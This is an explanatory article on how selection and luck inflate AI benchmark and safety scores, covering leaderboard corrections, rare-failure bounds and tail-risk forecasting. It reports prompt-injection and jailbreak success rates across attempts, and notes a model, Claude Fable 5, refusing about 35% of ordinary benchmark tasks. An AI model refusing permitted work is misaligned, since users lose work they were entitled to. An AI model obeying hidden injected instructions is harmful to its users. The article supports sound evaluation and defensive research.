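The top agent on a leaderboard is usually not as good as its score, even if it is the best. It finished first partly through good luck, and that luck won't carry over to new tasks. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It also occurs when a developer tries many versions of an agent and publishes only the best one, so selection can inflate a score before it reaches any leaderboard.

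### How far ahead luck puts the best try

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of an agent, and their scores vary independently around the same true mean. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for how far the highest score lies above that mean on average, measured in standard errors:

E_N ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)).

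Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of values below it. With 20 tries, the two points are 1.64 and 2.09, so

E₂₀ ≈ 0.423 × 1.64 + 0.577 × 2.09 = 1.90.

If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of 20 will be about 3.8 points above the true mean on average. The approximation slightly overestimates this gap, giving 1.57 standard errors for ten tries instead of the exact 1.54.

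The inflation grows slowly after the first few tries. With the same standard error, the best score from 100 tries is about 5.1 points too high, and the best from 1,000 is about 6.5 points too high. More data reduces the inflation by shrinking the standard error.

Bailey and colleagues use this to work out how long a backtest (a simulation of a trading strategy on past prices) needs to be. For a strategy without skill, an annual Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of about 1/√y, so the best of N such strategies averages E_N/√y. With five years of data, this average reaches 1 at 45 strategies. The best of 45 reaches 1 only about 44% of the time, so they overstate the risk when they warn that anyone who tries more is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

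### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn the expected maximum into a test. They first work out the ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would reach on average,

SR₀ = √V × E_N,

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N tries. They then ask how many standard errors the chosen strategy is above that level, and convert the answer to a probability:

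DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (κ − 1)SR²/4) ].

T is the number of returns, and SR is the ratio for a single period, not a year. The skewness *s* is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis *κ* is higher when large gains or losses are more common. For a bell curve, *s* is 0 and *κ* is 3, so the denominator contains Lo's √(1 + SR²/2). Rare large losses make *s* negative and *κ* large, and both increase the standard error.

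Suppose a developer tries 20 trading agents and keeps the best, which has a monthly ratio of 0.40 over 60 months. The ratios of the 20 agents have a standard deviation of 0.13, so SR₀ is 0.25. If this had been the only agent tried and its returns followed a bell curve, the formula would give 99.8%. Counting all 20 tries lowers this to 87%. If the returns also have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it falls to 79%.

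The deflated ratio is stricter because it tests whether the agent's true ratio is above 0.25, not whether it is above zero. A result of 87% doesn't mean that the agent has an 87% chance of being skilled. It also doesn't correspond to a p-value of 0.13, since the best of 20 unskilled agents would reach 0.40 only about 2% of the time.

For an ordinary benchmark score, a developer can subtract E_N standard errors from the best result. A score of 68 from the best of 20 versions, with a standard error of 2, becomes 64.2. This assumes the versions are equally good, and it subtracts too much if some are better than others.

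### Why the count is hard to get

Anyone with the returns can calculate T, the skewness and the kurtosis, but only the developer knows N. Bailey and colleagues say that financial analysts rarely report it, and Yauney and Mimno found the same for the number of prompts tried. Even an honest developer may not know which tries to count, because a prompt abandoned after ten tasks also gave them a chance to get lucky, though a smaller one than a full run.

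Similar versions also inflate the best score less than different ones do. If the luck of any two versions has a correlation of ρ, the best one's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 is about 2.7 points too high, as it would be with six or seven independent tries, instead of 3.8. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns a set of results contains.

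Zhang reports a t-statistic of 2.00 for the language-model stock portfolio and describes it as "not deflated", meaning that it isn't corrected for the number of tries. Zhang tried at least eight sets of trading rules. The best of eight independent sets with no skill would have a t-statistic of about 1.5 on average. The eight were probably similar to one another, so 2.00 should be compared with a number somewhat lower than 1.5.

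A rough count of tries is good enough. If the developer made 40 tries instead of 20, the inflation is 4.4 points instead of 3.8. Reporting one try when there were 20 is a serious error, because readers then make no correction at all.

### Testing the best of many

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) gives a more general test that needs no formula for the maximum. White illustrates the problem with a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half the readers that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct forecast. If the scam starts with 1,024 readers, 32 will see five correct forecasts in a row.

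The null hypothesis is that even the best version is no better than a baseline. On a benchmark, the tester would build no-skill resamples as in the fund procedure, but compare average advantages over the baseline instead of t-statistics. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the top version beats the baseline by at least as much as the best version did in the real data.

The test uses the same resamples for every version, so researchers don't have to estimate how similar the versions are. But it requires task-level results for every version, including the failed ones. White adds that accounting for other people's searches requires their results too.

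The test can also miss a real improvement if the developer tried some versions with very erratic scores. An erratic version with a poor average can't win in the real data, but under the null hypothesis the test treats its average as equal to the baseline's, so it gets large leads by luck in the resamples. Using t-statistics reduces this problem.

### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about hidden tries concerns Chatbot Arena (later called LM Arena, now Arena). In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million votes with data on 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to identify anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Providers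 could see the variants' scores and choose which model to release. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests several variants and keeps the best. The paper gives two inconsistent results for this simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the first implies a standard deviation of 64 points among the variants' scores, and the second only 26.

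They also ran a small real test, entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to luck alone, so Arena's voters may really have preferred one version. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, as they disclose in the paper.

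LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, that any provider could test private variants, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. In its own simulation, the gain from testing 50 identical variants was about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and LMArena expected new votes to remove this gain over time. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that benchmarks are partly meant to identify which variant is truly better.

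The size of the gain from luck depends mainly on the number of votes. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 4.8 points. Picking the best of 27 identical variants would add about 10 points if each had as many votes as those 50 did, and about 17 points if each had 1,000.

Both sides can be right when the variants really differ. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant has 1,000 votes. The top-scoring variant will then score about 27 points above the average true rating. About 16 of those points are a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 11 are luck that will disappear when the variant is scored on new votes.

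A model that Arena's voters really do prefer may still be no better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that training a model largely on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

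LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its provider had tested more than ten variants at once. If the old votes still count towards the score, the new votes reduce the inflation due to luck but don't remove it. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones leaves 60% of the inflation.

By April 2026 the rule was broader. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score from votes collected before a model's release is preliminary until it has "enough" new votes. A provider that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A newer version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Providers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the provider.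 Singh and colleagues had asked for all scores to be public and for a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time. The policy includes neither, so readers still can't find N.

### Correcting a leaderboard for its own ranking

Selection inflates the top score even if every developer submits one version and hides nothing, because the leaderboard itself picks the winner from many noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates this inflation by ranking the models again on resampled tasks. For the model in place k, the adjustment is

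b(k) = √(m/N) × average of (resample score − original score),

where N is now the number of tasks and m is the smaller number drawn in each resample. The two scores belong to whichever model comes kth in that resample. The original score is that model's average on all N tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, N is 500 and m is 268. In a typical resample, the model that comes first scores about 1.5 points higher than it did on the full benchmark. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, scales this to the smaller amount of luck in a 500-task score and gives an adjustment of about 1.1 points for first place. Two entries tie for first with 79.2%. Subtracting the average of the first- and second-place adjustments, 0.9 points, gives each an adjusted score of 78.3%.

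Drawing fewer tasks matters when models are nearly tied. An ordinary bootstrap treats the gaps between observed scores as real, although luck produced part of them. The leader therefore stays first in too many resamples, and the bootstrap underestimates how much luck raised its score. Smaller resamples are noisier, so models with close scores change order more often. But if m, the number of tasks drawn, is too small, the noise also hides real gaps.

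The correction narrows an already small lead. The third-place score drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, almost level with the leaders. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry came first in 26.4%.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. A typical new record is therefore weak evidence of greater skill, although those seven increases were not necessarily pure luck, because the record each one broke was probably inflated too.

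Benchmarks with few tasks need much larger corrections:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| τ²-bench, airline tasks | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 |

Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

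### How well the correction works

To check the method, *SOTA or Luck?* randomly split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times. It used one half to pick the winner and the other to score the winner again. Averaged across benchmarks, the absolute error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. For SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. These errors are larger than on a full benchmark because each half has only half the tasks.

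In 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true abilities were known, the method cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. It reduced the typical error in a single winner's score (the root mean square) much less, from 1.97 to 1.55, because it doesn't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

The theory assumes that tasks are independent and that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between them. The first assumption does little harm on SWE-bench Verified, where resampling whole software projects changed the adjustment for first place only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. The second can cause overcorrection. In a simulation of two models with true solve rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the better one wins nearly every time and its score has almost no inflation, yet the method still subtracts 0.18 points on average. When the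 true rates are 50% and 50.5%, the method reduces the inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22.

The method uses one published set of results per entry, so it captures luck that varies independently from task to task but misses luck that affects a whole run. It also can't correct for unreported tries. If every developer had published the best of ten runs, all the scores would be too high, and the resampling would not reveal it.

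### A set of plausible winners

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examines whether the top-ranked model is truly the best, rather than how much its score overstates its ability. On data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time. The paper therefore replaces the single winner with a set of models that should include the true best at least 95% of the time. These sets contained 8 to 35 models in its tests.

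*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced a similar method that economists have since used for forecasting models. Fewer models remain in the set when the data are more informative.

A set is more useful for choosing a model, because the reader can pick the cheapest one in it, while an adjusted score is more useful for estimating how often a model will succeed. A choice can be reasonable even when the chance of having picked the best model is low. In the simulation with success rates of 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, but picking it lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point.

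The leading group in *SOTA or Luck?* is a looser version of such a set. On SWE-bench Verified, the group contains 13 models when each model's range of ranks covers 80% of the resamples, and 24 when it covers 95%.

### Why erratic policies need a larger correction

The expected lead of the best try is E_N times the standard deviation of the tries, so repeated tries help an erratic policy most. If a steady policy's runs have a standard deviation of 1 point and an erratic one's have 5, the best of 20 runs is on average 1.9 points too high for the steady policy and 9.5 for the erratic one. Subtracting 5.7 points from both, the correction for a typical spread of 3 points, would leave the erratic policy's score 3.8 points too high and the steady policy's 3.8 points too low. The erratic policy's advantage is another reason to gamble in a contest for first place.

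Correcting by rank has the same weakness, because *SOTA or Luck?* applies the same adjustment to whichever model holds a given place on the leaderboard. Suppose two policies both have a true score of 60, but one has a standard error of 2 points and the other 6. Each wins half the time. The steadier policy averages 60.5 when it wins and the noisier one 64.5, so winning scores are 2.5 points too high on average. Subtracting exactly 2.5 points from the winner's score still leaves the noisier policy 2 points too high on average when it wins, and the steadier one 2 points too low.

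This matters less on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified. With one pass-or-fail attempt per task, two policies with the same success rate have the same standard error, as agents A and B did. It matters more with graded scores, where two policies can have the same average but very different spreads. Shrinking each score according to its own standard error, as in the first section, lowers the erratic policy's score more.

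The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks. The new score isn't inflated by the selection, because it played no part in choosing the winner. Only the winner has to run again, though it may need several runs if its scores vary a lot. The developer must also accept the result, because retesting until the score looks good would select for lucky scores again.

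## Safety scores and rare failures

In safety testing, a lucky policy is one whose failures did not appear. Suppose a policy does something harmful once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it passes 300 independent tests without a failure is

0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74.

Its record is then identical to that of a policy that never fails, just as a trader who risks a rare disaster can have a perfect record for years. But over a million uses, the policy that can fail would cause harm about 1,000 times.

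### What a clean test rules out

A clean test does rule out high failure rates. A policy that fails with probability p on each use passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, which could still mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. For 90% confidence, 0.10 replaces 0.05 in the calculation. At that level, *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies trained by trial and error, needs about 45 tests without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5%. If any tests fail, more are needed. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two.

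Public safety benchmarks are large enough for common failures and much too small for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a policy would get a clean result by luck:

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

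AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. A clean run of 520 tests is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that for common failures a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. However, when the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, even one failure in 520 tests favours the lower rate, because a policy that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

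The bound assumes independent tests, but many safety benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. Suppose 300 prompts come in 30 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. Under the clustering formula in "Measuring how much a score varies between runs", the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, which raises the bound from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten prompts in a family always gave the same result, the bound would be 9.5%. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly, since the formula is only approximate here.

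The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks represent deliberate misuse.

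*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) suggests a more realistic test. Developers take anonymised conversations with earlier models, have the new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. They can publish the expected failure rates before release and compare them with the rates users encounter afterwards.

### Testing until a version passes

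Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent, each of which fails 1% of the time, and gives each one 100 tests. Any one version has a 37% chance of passing cleanly. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)¹⁰ = 0.99.

The developer can therefore almost always find a version with a perfect record, even though all ten are equally unsafe. If only one version is tested, 100 clean tests give an upper bound of 3%. To allow for a search over N independent versions, the tester replaces the 0.05 in the formula with 1 − 0.95^(1/N). With ten versions, the bound rises to 5.1%.

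Repairing an agent and rerunning the same tests causes a similar problem, because a repair may fix only the cases that failed. As with capability scores, a fresh set of tests removes the effect of the search. In this example, the chosen version would pass all of another 100 tests only 37% of the time.

A developer can also get a passing result by extending the test. Suppose a policy fails exactly 1% of the time. The developer runs 299 tests, continues to 473 if there were failures, and then to 628 if there were still too many. Any one of these test lengths, fixed in advance, would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the policy, but the option to extend raises that chance to 9%.

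*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. It covers new kinds of failure because developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they know about.

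The underlying idea comes from Good (1953), who studied how to estimate the chance that the next animal observed will belong to a new species. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 tests turn up four kinds of failure once each, about 0.4% of future uses should reveal a new kind. On records of real coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than a standard method that allows only one look at the data. Its basic version requires the test tasks to come from the same mix as real use.

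### Which summaries hide a disaster

Failure rates don't measure severity. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose agent C makes a minor mistake in one use out of ten and loses 1 point each time, while agent D causes a disaster in one use out of 1,000 and loses 100 points each time. Both lose 0.1 points per use on average, but D's losses are more spread out (a mean-preserving spread of C's).

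| Summary | Agent C | Agent D | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 0.1% | D |
| Pass^10 (no failure in ten uses) | 35% | 99% | D |
| Severity-weighted loss per use | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| Worst loss in ten uses, on average | 0.65 | 1.00 | C |
| Mean of the worst 1% of uses | 1 | 10 | C |

The average failure rate and pass^10 hide D's disasters because they count every failure equally. Severity-weighted loss measures the damage but not how concentrated it is. Scoring each agent by its worst result in ten uses separates the agents only slightly, because ten uses rarely include a disaster.

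The last row is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Let VaR_u (value at risk) be the smallest loss that at least a share u of outcomes do not exceed. Then

CVaR_α = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ VaR_u du,

where the integral runs from α to 1. With α = 0.99, this is the average loss in the worst 1% of uses. For D, the worst ten uses in 1,000 contain one loss of 100 and nine of zero, so the average is 10.

*SHARP* (2026), which measures social harm in language models' answers, uses the CVaR of the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety comparison. It defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above VaR_α. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, but not when most losses are exactly zero. Agent D's VaR at 0.99 is zero, so the second definition averages over every use and gives D 0.1. C still gets 1, so D would look ten times safer.

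Summarising repeated answers by majority vote also hides rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 answers to each prompt from the small model Llama 3.1 8B and gave the prompt the label that most of its answers received. A single answer agreed with that label 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers agreed 95% of the time. A prompt that produces one harmful answer in 20 is still labelled "safe" under this method.

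### What Rabanser and colleagues measured

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

- Consistency measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness measures how well an agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
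- Safety measures how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

The study covered 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, and further runs tested the effects of faults and reworded instructions. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period. The gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on the assistant tasks, even though accuracy rose.

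Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and they often failed tasks they had solved before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Recent models' stated confidence was more accurate overall, but on the assistant tasks it had not become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

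The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the observed pass rate on a task. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time on every task. Agent B, which has a 0.6 chance of solving each task, has a true value of 0.04 but would average about 0.23 with five runs per task, because a few runs often agree by luck.

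The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of violations),

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging could hide rare disasters. The safety score is itself an average, however. An agent with a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a minor violation in 4%. The separate severity measure, which they also report, does distinguish the two.

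In customer service, the newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but the test is small. Even if a model had no severe violations in five runs of 26 tasks, the upper bound on their rate would be 2.3%, or 11% if the five runs of each task always had the same result. A language model judged the violations, which adds another source of error.

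### Attack rates depend on the number of attempts

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves, and it rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% rate came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% rate came from a single response, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

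They also reran part of the experiment with many sampling settings. The chance of success on one attempt stayed at about 20% in most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the model's answers became more random. More requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Agents A and B differed in the same way, except that here pass@k measures harm.

Grading errors can distort comparisons even when the number of attempts is the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

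Developers' *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models, sometimes give results for different numbers of attempts. Many of these results concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the following rates from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the rates that would result if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

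| Attempts | Reported success rate | With equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The real rates rise more slowly, probably because attempts succeed easily in some cases and almost never in others. Readers therefore can't calculate the 100-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate, so developers need to publish both.

The rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gives a rate of zero in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts fell to 57.1%.

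Few developers publish this much. VentureBeat later found that Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 covered four settings and included repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for one setting, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A company that reports 200 attempts can easily look less safe than one that reports a single attempt or nothing.

By July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. In a separate Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

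Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated. The card for Claude 2, an older model, reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

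### Forecasting failures before they appear

A pass-or-fail record cannot separate a safe policy from a lucky one, but testers of language models can often measure more than whether a failure occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it will produce a harmful answer, even for queries that have not yet done so. It then uses the riskiest test queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

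The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and rare events. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If the top of the distribution has a common shape known as a Gumbel tail, the score exceeded by one query in n satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a −ln p of 12, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 9. The factor is 0.75, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is 9 × 0.75², or about 5.1. The riskiest query would then produce harm about 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest query in the test.

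This also gives a forecast of the total risk, the chance that at least one query in the deployment produces harm:

1 − Π(1 − p_i).

The probability that at least one query produces harm can be high even if each query is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harm, it is about 63%.

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the worst query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value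 method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look safe to release.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful wording. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key harmful detail. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

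The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, as do users who find new applications. A line fitted to only ten queries is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and it can't predict a failure whose trigger resembles none of them. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. A popular model receives billions of queries, so a forecast for its deployment would have to extrapolate much further.

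Other methods estimate rare probabilities without waiting for failures to occur naturally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) divides the path to severe behaviour into stages and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. If one answer in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those is severe, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000.

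These estimates can also be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compared estimates from several methods with known probabilities. Some estimates fell to zero, and one method overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events the most.

### Noisy scores and policies that refuse everything

Scores based on the worst outcomes are noisy because they depend on few results. With 300 tests, the worst 1% is only three results. Agent D's true CVaR at that level is 10, but 74% of the time the tests contain no disaster and the estimate is zero. Another 22% of the time they contain exactly one, and the estimate is 33. With 10,000 tests, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.

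Testers can use their budget better by concentrating on the parts of a task that most affect the worst results. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) does this by running a small pilot test, then taking extra samples of the steps that contribute most to the uncertainty. For a small test, an upper bound on the rate of severe failures is less misleading than a ranking by CVaR.

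The other common objection is that worst-case scores favour a policy that refuses everything, since it never causes harm by acting. Solving this requires measuring helpfulness on legitimate tasks alongside safety, including harmless requests that look risky, rather than more testing. A policy that refuses everything then scores perfectly on safety and zero on helpfulness.

The two scores should stay separate, because averaging them would let extra helpfulness offset a disaster. A tester can instead set a limit on severe failures and choose the most helpful policy that meets it. Unnecessary refusals are much easier to measure than disasters. If a policy refuses 5% of 250 harmless prompts, the standard error is only 1.4 percentage points.

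Reporting failures per completed task is another useful check. If agent D refuses half of all requests at random, it causes half as many disasters per request but also completes half as many tasks, so disasters per completed task stay the same. That rate falls only if D refuses riskier requests more often than safer ones.

Refusals can also complicate capability scores, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. Vals AI, a testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the older model's answers, which is closer to what a customer would get. The other counted every refusal as a failure, which is closer to what Fable 5 does by itself.

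## Designing and auditing a scoring rule

The designer of a scoring rule can keep out much of the luck that readers would otherwise have to estimate. The designer has to make most of the decisions before the first results come in. A designer who has seen the scores can pick a rule that favours a particular entrant, and even an honest designer who tries several rules is more likely to get a striking ranking by chance.

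### Deciding before the scores come in

The designer should start with the intended use, which determines whether the average, the best or the worst attempt matters. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect them to work every time. If users make a single attempt and can tolerate an occasional failure, the average is the right score. If failures do serious damage, the designer needs one of the tail measures in "Safety scores and rare failures".

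The right scoring rule can change as agents improve. Anthropic suggests that once agents pass nearly all the tasks in a capability test, developers should keep the tasks as a regression test, which checks that a new version can still do what the old one could. Reliability then matters most, so pass^k becomes more useful than pass@k.

The designer can then settle the rest in this order:

1. **Runs:** how many each entrant gets, who carries them out, and how crashes count.
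2. **Submissions:** how many versions a developer may enter, and whether all their scores become public.
3. **Errors:** what a wrong answer costs compared with no answer, which the models should know too.
4. **Exposures:** the time, compute, tools and hardware that every entrant gets.
5. **Null model:** the no-skill entrant that a score has to beat.

The null model comes last because it depends on the other four, including the number of tries.

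Hardware affects scores and is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. The top entries on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart, so developers who test on different machines can't reliably compare their scores.

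### What each remedy costs

Averaging several runs is the simplest way to reduce luck, but halving run luck takes four times as many runs, and adding runs doesn't reduce task luck.

Another option is to rank entrants by a *lower confidence bound*, such as the average minus 1.64 standard errors. An entrant then needs a high score and good evidence for it. Suppose two policies both average 60 with a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, but one has 25 runs and the other has four. Their lower bounds are 58.4 and 55.9. The rule therefore favours entrants with more runs, and a developer with a larger budget can buy a higher rank. Giving everyone the same number of runs removes this advantage, but the rule still penalises erratic policies. That penalty suits a customer-service agent but not a program that searches for proofs.

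Publishing tiers instead of exact ranks avoids presenting tiny differences as real. On τ²-bench, *SOTA or Luck?* puts five of the seven models in the leading tier for airline tasks, five for retail and one for telecom. Exact ranks further down a leaderboard can mean very little. On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for ninth place each have an 80% interval from 5th to 21st.

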